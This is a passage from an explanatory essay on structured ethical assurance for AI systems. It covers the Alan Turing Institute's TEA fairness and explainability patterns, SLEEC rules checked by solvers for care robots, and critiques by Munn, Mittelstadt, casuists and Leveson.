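| System deployment | Putting the model into a working system; training users; monitoring; updating or withdrawing the model | When declining performance should trigger a change |

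The phases overlap, and Burr and Leslie draw them as a spiral because withdrawing or replacing a model starts a new round of planning. Throughout the project, the team repeats a cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying. Burr and Leslie illustrate this cycle with a hypothetical hospital tool that uses symptoms and physical measurements to predict which incoming patients are likely to deteriorate.

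When the team reflects, it chooses a goal and makes it specific. It might claim that the tool helps to advance health equity when healthcare professionals use it in a formal healthcare setting, and define "health equity" in a linked box. It then looks for problems throughout the lifecycle. For instance, if many local patients have poor working conditions and the data don't include information about those conditions, the tool may misjudge those patients. The team may also find that the likely harms outweigh the benefits and decide not to build the tool.

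The team then acts on what it has found and turns its actions into property claims, the sub-claims beneath the goal. Some concern the system, such as a claim that clinicians can challenge its assessments. Others concern the project, such as a claim that independent experts checked the data for bias before model development began. They might look for bias that arises when people with poor access to healthcare are missing from the records or have had fewer tests.

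The team collects evidence for the claims, such as the experts' report. One document can support several claims. For example, an equality impact assessment might help to show whom the team consulted and which risks it identified.

Burr and Leslie add a statement, which Toulmin called a "warrant", explaining why the evidence supports the claim. A knock at the door is good evidence that a friend has arrived only if you are expecting her. In the hospital example, test results might show that the model satisfies a particular statistical constraint. They support the claim of fair outputs only if that constraint is the right one for this hospital. The warrant Burr and Leslie suggest is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after deliberation.

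The consultation is therefore a premise of the argument. Evidence that the group was unrepresentative would be a defeater for the claim that the outputs are fair, even if every test result were accurate. A representative group could also choose badly, so recording the group's reasons as well as its decision would strengthen the argument.

A team may not be able to write its warrants until it has chosen its claims and evidence. Burr and Leslie recognise that this could lead the team to invent reasons for decisions it has already made. They recommend outlining the argument and the evidence the team expects to need at the start, filling in the details as the project proceeds, and continuing to revise the case once people are using the system.

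### The fairness pattern for mental health technologies

The Alan Turing Institute used its workshops to design patterns for fairness and explainability. The top claim of the fairness pattern covers the distribution of harms and benefits, as well as broader injustices such as harmful portrayals of marginalised groups. Boxes beside it describe the system, its context of use and its stakeholders. The Institute added the stakeholder box, which traditional safety cases lack, to emphasise consultation.

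Four groups of claims support the top claim. They rest on a distinction between negative duties, such as not discriminating, and positive duties, such as helping the people who most need support. An app could avoid harming or discriminating against anyone and still benefit only a few users or none.

The institute does not prescribe what evidence to use, because suitable evidence depends on the technology, its use and its audience, and because many of the relevant standards do not exist yet. The evidence below is therefore for a hypothetical app that a public health service offers to people waiting for therapy. The app recommends exercises and alerts a nurse when a user seems to be getting worse.

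For bias mitigation, the team must show how it identified, assessed and reduced biases throughout the lifecycle. There are too many kinds of bias to list in one pattern, so the institute concentrates on open methods that let stakeholders judge whether the team has dealt with enough of them. For example, while analysing data, the app's developers might notice that their records cover only people who finished a course of exercises and omit anyone who gave up because they felt worse. As evidence, the team could offer a log of each bias it considered and what it did about it, with comments from users who reviewed the log.

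For non-exclusion, the team must show that the technology does not widen inequalities by overlooking circumstances such as poverty or poor education. Some projects may only need to make their screens accessible to people with disabilities, but a team working in a public health service must also consider whether some patients will have to accept an inferior alternative. These questions arise during planning and again when the service introduces the app. Evidence might include trials with people who struggle to read or who own old phones, and a comparison of waiting times for face-to-face therapy before and after the launch.

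Non-discrimination concerns how the system treats different groups, including those with characteristics that Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects. The team must explain why it chose any statistical measure of fairness it uses, since such measures can conflict. The institute also urges teams to consider disadvantages outside the Act, for instance in housing or employment, and to consult experts on unfamiliar subjects. The app's developers would address much of this while training and testing the model. They could report how often the app misses a user who is getting worse, broken down by sex, ethnicity and housing situation, and explain why they consider missed cases more serious than false alarms.

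The goal of equitable impact adds the positive duties. The team must consider whether the technology benefits users, giving extra weight to the most disadvantaged, whether it supports users' autonomy, and whether the benefits last. An app's reminders may stop working after a few weeks, or a company may offer a free service and later charge users who have come to depend on it. Most of the evidence has to come from monitoring, so before launch the team can offer only trial results and a monitoring plan. After launch, it could follow up with users at six and 12 months to ask whether they have made progress they value.

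In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) sketched an assurance case for heart-imaging software. They linked similar claims to parts of the project: bias mitigation to the project's lifecycle, non-discrimination to the model's outcomes, and equitable impact to the system.

The institute does not present the four groups of claims as sufficient for fairness. A team may change a claim that doesn't fit its setting, such as one about self-determination when severe psychosis prevents a patient from deciding for himself. A team could also use this freedom to drop a claim it could not support, and a reader can detect this only if the team records what it changed and why.

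### The explainability pattern

The institute distinguishes interpretability, the ability to understand how an algorithm works, from explainability, which includes communicating that understanding to people with different needs. A developer might understand a model but explain it badly to a patient. The pattern covers explanations of particular results and of how people designed and governed the system.

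Four groups of claims again support the top claim:

- Transparency and accountability: the team records who was responsible for the project, why it included or excluded certain data, who paid for the work and what conflicts of interest existed.
- Responsible project governance: the team involves people in defining the problem and deciding how to use data, obtains enough information to interpret the model, and communicates it accessibly.
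- Informed and autonomous decision-making: users receive enough explanation without being overwhelmed, and can challenge a result as well as hear the reasons for it.
- Sustainable impact: explanations remain useful over time. A chatbot that keeps giving the same irrelevant explanation will lose a user's trust.

Workshop participants who had used mental health technologies asked for the information about funding. Who funds an app affects whether a patient has reason to believe the company's account of it. A computer scientist working on interpretability might never have thought to ask, because the sponsor's identity has no bearing on how the algorithm works.

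### The platform

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York developed the free TEA platform. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, as it stood in January 2026, the platform includes a tool for building cases, training materials and a place to share work. Users draw their arguments in a notation that is simpler than GSN but cannot express some of the relationships that GSN can. Burr and Leslie wanted people without technical training to be able to take part.

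A "Discover" section lets users browse cases and patterns that teams have made public, and adapt the patterns for their own projects. Users can comment on an element of a case, for example to question whether a survey supports the claim above it. Each team controls who can view, comment on or edit its case, so outsiders can check an argument only if the team lets them. The developers plan to let the community write plugins.

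The platform helps a team organise evidence, which may come from other techniques such as bias audits or impact assessments. The UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques, launched in June 2023, includes examples of these. In a case study on the government's website, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, the platform's developers acknowledge that wide consultation may require significant time and organisational capacity, and they suggest a lighter process where appropriate. But a team that shortens the process by consulting fewer people will weaken any claim that depends on people's agreement.

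The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an undated note, describes three new draft patterns for digital twins, which are computer models that developers update with data from the particular physical things they represent. One pattern is for explainable twins in health, one is for safe and fair twins in infrastructure, and one is for accurate twins of the natural environment.

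### How TEA differs from a fixed template

Burr and Leslie accept that experts could prescribe patterns, but think patterns have more authority if they come from existing cases or from deliberation with stakeholders. Suppose several teams write cases about protecting human dignity when courts use automated decisions, and all arrive at the same structure. Burr and Leslie would take this as a reason for later teams to start from that structure. That is a good reason only if the teams worked independently, since their structures could also match because they all started by copying the same public case.

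TEA also lets a team argue for one principle at a time. This keeps the task manageable, and a company that has never written an assurance case can start with a single goal. The institute offers five principles (sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship), but a team can use its own.

But the principles are hard to separate. Burr and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that its developers call safe because it is right for 98 of 100 patients. If the other two patients are the only members of their group, the tool fails everyone in that group. Its safety then depends on who the patient is, which is also a question of fairness. The institute's patterns overlap too, since autonomy appears under both fairness and explainability.

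Burr and Leslie therefore describe several ways to combine two goals and leave the choice to the team. The team can put explainability under fairness or fairness under explainability, connect both to shared sub-claims, or write two separate cases. If it writes separate cases, it may never have to defend the balance between the goals. The developers of the therapy app might choose a simple model that patients can understand, although a more complex one would miss fewer people from small minority groups. They could then write a strong case for explainability and a weaker but passable one for fairness, without arguing that clearer explanations justify missing more of these people. In PRAISE, by contrast, the operator has to bring benefits, harms and constraints on autonomy together in the justice module.

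Cases are also harder to compare when each team defines its own claims. If one therapy app's developers define fairness as equal accuracy and another's as greater benefit for the poorest users, a health service cannot tell from the two cases which app is fairer. Burr and colleagues cite research on hospital safety cases that found uneven quality made it harder to identify patterns across settings. They want the platform's users to adopt shared vocabulary, searchable tags and standard data formats. These would make relevant claims easier to find, but would not make two definitions of fairness equivalent. PRAISE provides common headings, but Porter and colleagues leave many of the measurements unsettled, so operators could still fill its matrices with ratings that nobody can compare.

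Supporters of PRAISE can reply that it is a hybrid, because stakeholders also help to complete its argument and may change its structure. TEA's patterns, in turn, give teams a structure before they begin. The two groups of researchers overlap, since Porter and Habli helped write the 2024 TEA report. That report describes the ability to build a case from reusable modules, which PRAISE already has, as a priority for the TEA platform.

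The remaining disagreement is largely about what happens by default. An operator that leaves justice out of a PRAISE argument has visibly departed from the template, whereas a TEA team can write a case about explainability alone, and a reader may not notice that it never discusses fairness. But stakeholders given a finished template may spend their time filling it in instead of questioning it. A fixed template therefore seems better suited to a regulator deciding whether to approve a system, and TEA to a team still finding out what its users care about.

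### Who takes part, and whether public reason can correct for the rest

Workshops on a therapy app are likely to attract people who have free time, speak confidently and already like apps. People who stopped using an app because it made them feel worse, or who cannot afford a smartphone, are less likely to come, and they may have the strongest objections. About 45 people helped to write the digital twin patterns, and the Alan Turing Institute describes them as researchers and developers of digital twins. People who depend on a bridge or a power line may have different ideas about what makes its digital twin fair.

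Publishing a case online would not necessarily bring in the missing people, because commenters decide for themselves whether to take part. The developers of the heart-imaging software found it difficult to collect feedback through GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and suspect that some users would rather email than open an account. Burr and Leslie recommend that teams identify the stakeholders, reflect on how their own backgrounds may affect their judgement, and follow a fair procedure. The team still has to decide whether its group is representative enough.

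Assurance cases also tend to be one-sided, because a developer normally presents only the argument in favour of its system. As a check on this, Burr and colleagues propose "public reason", the idea that people who justify a decision to others should rely on principles that everyone could accept as a basis for discussion. Burr and colleagues connect this idea with contractualism, Scanlon's tradition in moral philosophy. They want teams to expose their cases to public criticism and to defend their choices with reasons based on such principles. They concede that most cases will fall far short of the ideal, but think teams can still aim for impartiality, consistency and mutual respect.

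The same check could help when participants are unrepresentative. Suppose a workshop of smartphone owners agrees that patients who refuse the app should wait longer for therapy. If their only reason is that they like the app, they have given the other patients no reason to accept the longer wait. A better argument might be that the app frees therapists' time and so shortens the wait for everyone. The other patients could accept this reason, and its truth could be checked against the health service's waiting times.

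Workshop participants can use public reason impartially and still approve a dangerous design if nobody there knows about the danger. For example, some users may share a phone with an abusive partner who could read the app's messages. Publication lets outsiders point out such dangers, but privacy, commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse may limit what a team can publish. Burr and Leslie also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that many people find it hard to check information for themselves.

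The standard of reasonableness may favour educated and articulate people. Burr and colleagues note that people may undervalue or misrepresent patients' testimony about their own lives. A patient who says an app makes him feel watched may have a serious complaint about autonomy, even if he cannot phrase it as a general principle. Someone with more experience of public debate could help him express it, but only if the team has invited him and listened to him. Public reason can therefore supplement efforts to recruit the missing participants but cannot replace those efforts. The app's developers would still need to find people who had stopped using it and ask them why.

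## Ethical principles written as rules a computer can check

An operator that uses PRAISE must show that its robo-taxis do not "unduly" nudge passengers, but careful readers may disagree about what "unduly" means. Some researchers try to avoid such disagreements by turning each principle into rules precise enough for software to check. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) call their version of this approach "the only way to ensure" that a machine acts as a person following the same norms would. They want developers to verify before deployment that a system obeys its rules, and to cancel the project if it cannot.

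SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule specifies what a system must do when a particular event occurs, and lists the exceptions. The rules have exact meanings, unlike the ordinary-language documents in which AI companies describe how their chatbots should behave. Much of this work comes from the University of York, and Habli co-wrote both PRAISE and the paper that introduced SLEEC rules.

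### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen and a link to a human support team, and it can open and close the curtains. The user wears a smartwatch that detects falls.

In the first of the method's five stages, users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers list the principles that matter in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed, including justice and not harming others, and add principles from law, professional codes and local custom. They do not rank the principles. For the dressing robot, the relevant principles include autonomy, privacy, doing good and avoiding harm.

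In the second stage, the participants connect these principles to what the robot can do. A robot can't act on a principle as abstract as "autonomy", so they choose a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle. The user's assent can stand in for autonomy, for example, because the robot can ask a question and recognise the answer. The participants then write simple preliminary rules, such as that when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.

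Next, they look for ways each rule could undermine a principle. If the user is undressed, opening the curtains could expose her to the neighbours. In the fourth stage, they treat this as a conflict between autonomy and privacy and decide which matters more here. Townsend and colleagues choose privacy and add an exception so that, if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why.

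The fifth stage is to examine the revised rule for new problems. A user may become very upset when a machine refuses to obey her, so Townsend and colleagues add a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if she is "highly distressed", even if she is undressed. They record that the first exception helps privacy but harms autonomy and psychological health, and that the second has the opposite effects.

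The second exception requires the robot to recognise distress. The law may require it to tell the user that it is analysing her emotions, so another rule covers this. The participants repeat the process until they judge that further exceptions would make no relevant difference.

The finished rule gives a user who objects calmly less control over her own curtains than one who panics. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the participants. Their method at least puts this trade-off in a single sentence that a carer or user can read and dispute.

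### What a rule means to a computer

To make such rules precise, researchers designed a small language that resembles English. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give this version of the curtain rule:

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
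| Trigger | when OpenCurtainRequest | The user asks the robot to open the curtains. |
| Response | then OpenCurtain | The robot opens them. |
| Time limit | within 30 minutes | The time runs from the request. |
| Exception | unless underDressed | The robot has no duty to open them if the user is underdressed when she asks. |

Names that begin with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant. Names that begin with a small letter are measures, which are values the robot can read at any time.

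A rule's formal meaning is defined using traces. A trace is a finite list of moments in a possible history, each with a time, a set of events and a value for every measure. A trace fulfils the curtain rule if every request made at time *t* by a user who is not underdressed has a matching OpenCurtain event between *t* and *t* + 30 minutes. A trace fulfils a rule set if it fulfils every rule in the set. Feng and colleagues call the collection of all such traces the behaviour that the rules accept.

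Someone reading the English version of the rule might miss two consequences of this definition. Suppose the user is dressed when she asks at 9:00 and undresses at 9:05. The robot must still open the curtains by 9:30, because the exception depends only on what she was wearing at 9:00. If she is undressed when she asks, the rule neither requires the robot to open the curtains nor forbids it, so a robot that immediately exposed her to the street would comply. Townsend and colleagues' longer version does require the robot to leave the curtains closed, and a programmer who wanted that protection would have to write it into the formal rule.

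### How a solver finds faults

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates each rule into a logical formula and passes the formulas to a solver, a program that searches for a trace that makes them all true. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists, and the tool uses the result to identify the clauses responsible for a fault.

To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver looks for a trace that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. Suppose a second rule makes the robot signal immediately when a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and a third makes it open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Any robot that obeys these two rules will also meet the 30-minute limit, so the original rule is redundant. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the original would no longer be redundant.

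To find gaps in the rules, people describe an event they want to prevent, such as the robot opening the curtains while the user is undressed. The solver then looks for a trace that contains this event and breaks no rule. Such a trace exists when the formal curtain rule is the only rule in the set.

Rules can also be too strict for the system to do its job. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Its designers also want it to stay with the user for half an hour, but these rules require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

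Conflicts can be harder to see because they may arise only when several things happen close together. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot with two emergency rules. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

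Suppose a man falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1:

1. His refusal forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4.
2. The alarm requires a call between minute 1 and minute 3.
3. The whole of the second period lies inside the first, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

More generally, an alarm at minute *s* requires the robot to call by minute *s* + 2. If *s* + 2 is no later than 4, the robot is not allowed to call in time, so the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and call before minute 5.

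Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict because the robot would always have at least a minute to make the call. But the man's refusal would then block the call for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. A ban that ended early only if a smoke alarm sounded would protect his choice better. Their description of the software that controls the running robot does give the alarm priority, but their revised rules omit this, so a check of those rules does not cover it. A solver can confirm that a repair removes a conflict, but people have to decide which rule to relax.

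The rule about falls also fails when the person is unconscious and cannot assent. It uses assent as a proxy for autonomy and treats silence as refusal, so it forbids the robot from calling for help for someone who urgently needs it. Calinescu and colleagues propose applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot would then need a new ability to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

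Other tools check pairs of rules for conflicts using a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible behaviours. Its output is hard for a lawyer or an ethicist to read, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a large language model to explain the conflicts in ordinary language. The model checker's guarantee does not cover that explanation, which the language model could get wrong.

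### How well the tools work

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules in nine sets. The rules covered systems including care robots, a factory robot that works beside people, a forest-protection system, hospital triage, a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles, and software that checks contracts against European data protection law. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. The tool then analysed each set in less than a minute.

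According to the paper's detailed results, the teams accepted 68 of the reported faults as genuine and rejected six as false alarms. The genuine faults were 38 gaps, 20 conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases where the rules were too strict. Every set had at least one gap. 60% of the teams' repairs added a rule, which suggests that the tool helped people notice what they had left out.

The number of faults is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 62, but a later paper on the same tool, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), *LEGOS-SLEEC*, gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The people who confirmed the faults had not developed the method, but they were co-authors of the 2024 paper. This matters little for conflicts, because anyone can check the times and conditions, but it matters more for gaps, which made up over half the total, because people must decide whether the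 behaviour is bad. One team, for example, had to discuss whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health.

The tool also detects only some of the conflicts that depend on circumstances, so some may remain even when it reports none. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the faults people would have found with more time or another method.

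Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool after early users complained that they could not tell what was wrong when they made a typing mistake or used an undefined event. They then asked a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor to try the old and new versions on different rule sets. All four worked faster with the new version. Time spent on conflicts fell by about 23% for the doctor and 60% for the psychologist. Kolyakov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to autocomplete, but some of it may come from the difficulty of the particular rule sets. The experiment did not compare either version with working by hand.

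### What the checks leave out

A set of rules can be logically consistent and still be ethically wrong. Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot closes the curtains before it dresses the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above. But a user on the fifth floor may live opposite another block of flats, where neighbours could see in. The solver would detect this problem only if someone had already listed neighbours in tall buildings as a concern. Townsend and colleagues accept that privacy rules do not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which shows how standard logic software can process SLEEC rules, also concludes that people must still review the ethics of the whole system.

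The rules depend on the robot's ability to recognise the situations they mention. To apply a rule about a user who is "highly distressed", a camera and a trained classifier have to detect high distress in someone who may be crying, shouting or completely silent. If the classifier misses this, the robot will keep the curtains closed and the solver will not detect the error, because it takes the value of each measure as given. Developers therefore have to test the classifier separately. Designers must also decide how often the robot should ask for consent again, since a person's consent may last for weeks while sensors update many times a second.

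Rules also cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Townsend and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they do not claim that their list of exceptions will ever be complete. In their view, people can add exceptions as they learn more. This may protect later users, but not the first person whose situation nobody considered.

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that people may fail to agree on the rules. In that case they would cancel the system, which they count as a good outcome because it prevents the deployment of a machine that might violate people's norms. But cancellation also means that a person who could have dressed with the robot's help may have to wait for a human carer.

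### Rules for a running robot

Rules are useful only if the robot follows them, so engineers can check its design before building it. They describe the design in a formal diagram and use a model checker to compare it with the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a care robot whose engineers have accidentally given its current task priority over emergencies, so it keeps fetching ingredients for dinner after a person falls. The model checker produces a trace in which the robot takes more than the permitted four minutes to call for help, and the engineers can use this trace to find the mistake.

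The finished robot may behave differently from the diagram, so proponents also want software to enforce the rules during operation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre follow their diet and exercise plans. The enforcement software surrounds the robot's ordinary programming. It monitors events, determines which of nine rules apply, and changes the robot's behaviour if necessary. Developers can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's other software.

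One of the nine rules applies during exercise sessions. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

- If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages him to continue.
- If it has already encouraged him, it asks through a screen what he would like, such as a longer rest.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

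De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the exceptions this way so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever a patient merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, so a patient with chest pain depends on software outside the nine rules. Evidence that the robot obeys those rules would therefore not show that the patient is safe.

In tests in simulation and on a real robot, the enforcement software reportedly kept the robot within the rules with negligible delay. This helps address the worry that such rules are never put into practice. However, the software can act only on what the robot's sensors detect, and it will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

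Townsend and colleagues suggest using the rules as part of the evidence in an argument that people can trust the robot. Habli and colleagues describe a larger structure, the BIG argument, that could include such evidence. It connects an ethics argument based on PRAISE with separate arguments about the safety of the whole system and of the AI models inside it.

In an argument of this kind, a successful check of the dressing robot would support the sub-claim that its design obeys the curtain rule. To conclude that the robot protects privacy, the developers would also have to argue that this is the right rule for the people who will use it, that the cameras can tell when someone is undressed, and that the finished robot matches the design. Records of consultation could support the first of these claims, and tests of the cameras and the finished robot could support the other two. If users later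 said they minded being seen by the robot's cameras more than being seen by the neighbours, the check would still be correct, but it would be much weaker evidence that the robot respects their privacy.

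## The case against structured ethical arguments

PRAISE, TEA and SLEEC rules all start from ethical principles, and PRAISE and TEA end in a document that argues for a conclusion. Some critics think that AI principles are too weak to build on. Others, many of them safety engineers, distrust any document written to show that a system is acceptable. This second group is criticising safety cases, but ethics cases are modelled on them and may share their faults.

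### Whether principles commit anyone to anything

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He considers them meaningless because people who accept the same words disagree about what follows from them. Almost everyone favours sustainability, and the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can define "justice" or "beneficence" to suit a product it has already designed.

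The principles are isolated because developers study and work in places that give little attention to ethics. Munn cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and reviews of university computing courses that leave ethics until the last few sessions or omit it. The principles are toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. In 2019, Google announced an outside council to review its AI work against its principles, but the council had no power to stop a project.

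Munn also cites two studies of developers. In the first, researchers told software engineers and students to consider their professional association's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between their decisions and those of a control group. In the second, researchers interviewed people at five companies that developed AI. All of them said ethics was important, but none said their development work took it into account.

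The first study tested a reminder of a general code, and its result shows that developers can know a set of principles without changing how they act. This does not show that ethics cases would fail too, because writing one demands much more of a team, which has to state specific claims and find evidence for them.

An assurance case partly answers the charge of meaninglessness. In the hospital booking example, the managers have to define "fairly" as a difference in waiting times of no more than three days, and the actual difference may turn out to be larger. Munn proposes something similar. He wants developers to break ethics down into "measurable metrics and discrete goals", and he praises audits and model cards, which a team could use as evidence in an ethics case. But the managers could still choose a definition of fairness that their tool already satisfies.

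The other two objections are harder to answer, because drawing a diagram doesn't reform a company's culture or subject it to fines. Munn wants accountability backed by lawsuits, fines and bans, and a voluntary ethics case lacks the legal force that offshore safety cases had. Preparing one also takes staff time. Munn complains that work on principles diverts money and people from more useful work, and that complaint would apply even to an accurate case if the team could have spent the time repairing the system.

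### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The principles in PRAISE come from medicine, where they have had considerable influence. Mittelstadt (*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, 2019) argues that they worked there because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

| Condition | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims | Doctors have a duty to put their patients' interests first | Private companies owe their main duty to shareholders |
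| Professional history | Codes have developed over centuries | Developers come from many fields, and their codes are short and general |
| Proven methods | Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn principles into practice | Methods exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities |
| Accountability | Patients can sue, and a doctor can lose her licence | A professional body can expel a member, who can go on working |

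Medicine learned much of its ethics from its own failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, told doctors to benefit their patients but paid little attention to what patients wanted. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the United States drew up new research rules in the 1970s after abuses including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers have not yet gone through comparable events and turned the lessons into specific duties.

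Mittelstadt's point about methods applies most directly to assurance cases. He argues that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the requirements derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. Everyone at the hospital may accept justice as a principle, but that gives them no reason to accept a margin of three days rather than one.

GSN does provide places for such justifications, and Burr and Leslie ask for a warrant linking each piece of evidence to its claim. Structured arguments therefore offer the kind of method that Mittelstadt finds missing, although they do not yet have the track record of medicine's methods.

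Whether the missing duty of care for other people's interests is a serious problem depends on who writes the case. If a hospital writes it, the hospital's doctors still owe duties to their patients, whoever built the software. A robo-taxi company has no comparable duty to put pedestrians' interests before its own, so it has a conflict of interest when it weighs their privacy against its profits.

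On accountability, Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made the code part of their culture and actively enforced it. An ethics case would probably depend on enforcement in the same way. Mittelstadt would keep principles, and he proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, independent ethical audits, and clear lines of accountability. An ethics case could help people carry out any of these.

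### Judging by comparison

Casuists, who hold that people should settle hard moral questions by comparing cases, have a more basic objection. They start with a case on which nearly everyone agrees and ask how closely the new one resembles it. In their view, principles are at best summaries of those judgements, so an argument that starts from "justice" and works down to a sub-claim is in the wrong order. In *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, the British innovation foundation Nesta also rejects the idea that people can deduce ethical conclusions from a set of principles.

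Stephen Toulmin, whose work on argument influenced GSN, was also one of the best-known modern defenders of casuistry. In the 1970s he worked with the American commission that drew up ethical guidelines for medical research. He noticed that its members often agreed on whether a particular experiment was acceptable but disagreed about which principles explained why.

A casuist can judge the booking tool without defining justice, by comparing it with other cases. Suppose the tool gives two patients the same slot when it predicts that one will not come. She might compare this with an airline that oversells a flight and pays volunteers to take a later one, which many people accept. Another comparison is a receptionist who gives worse appointments to everyone from a poor housing estate because people there often miss them, which few would defend. The tool is more like the receptionist if its predictions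 depend heavily on patients' addresses and nobody compensates those who have to wait.

Supporters of structured arguments can answer part of this objection. In PRAISE, participants revise principles in light of their judgements about particular situations, as the parents did over cameras outside the school. Authors could also compare two situations within a case, using one sub-claim to state their similarities and another to state that none of their differences matter. Readers could then challenge either sub-claim.

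Casuistry also needs settled cases, and AI has few. Mittelstadt observes that doctors seldom cite high-level principles on the ward and more often rely on precedents, and he calls for detailed studies of real AI systems to supply precedents for AI. Published ethics cases might help. But the casuists are right that a fixed template directs attention to its own headings. An operator could complete every PRAISE matrix without asking what people have thought about similar services.

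### Setting out to show that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the American presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people at the time were recommending safety cases for offshore drilling. After studying safety cases, she argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

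Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence in its favour. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson adds that people can always find some way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) concludes from earlier research that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

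Writing an ethics case is a similar task. A robo-taxi company that wants to claim nobody could reasonably reject its service has a motive to find passengers who like it and to rate taxi drivers' losses as moderate. The bias may be worse than in safety engineering, because the company has more freedom in rating a loss of privacy than in counting injuries.

Supporters reply that an explicit claim is easier to attack than an implicit one. If the company writes that its cameras do not unduly invade pedestrians' privacy, residents know exactly what to dispute. This is true of claims in the document, but bias also affects what it leaves out. Residents reading about cameras may not think to ask about the miners who dug up the minerals in the batteries.

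It is also uncertain whether a written argument helps a reviewer. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion of safety cases among engineers, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae of the University of York listed questions that he believed experiments could answer. They included whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how far someone can prime a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe. A clear argument might show the reviewer where to look, or it might lead her to follow the authors' reasoning.

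The other main reply is independent review. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case regimes in Britain and Australia, agrees with Leveson that confirmation bias is important. He says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014) that this is why both countries rely on rigorous challenge from the regulator. In the mailing-list discussion, the engineer Matthew Squair said he would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in the system had to review them mercilessly, and more still if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe.

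Leveson doubts that reviewers can do this work, because they suffer from the same bias and would need expertise in every method an applicant might choose. She describes a European regulator who said that regulators accepted applicants' probability calculations because the systems in his industry were too complex for them to understand in detail. When she asked how he could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

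Reviewers also cost money. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Ethics cases would need reviewers who understand machine learning, statistics and moral argument, and who know something about the people affected.

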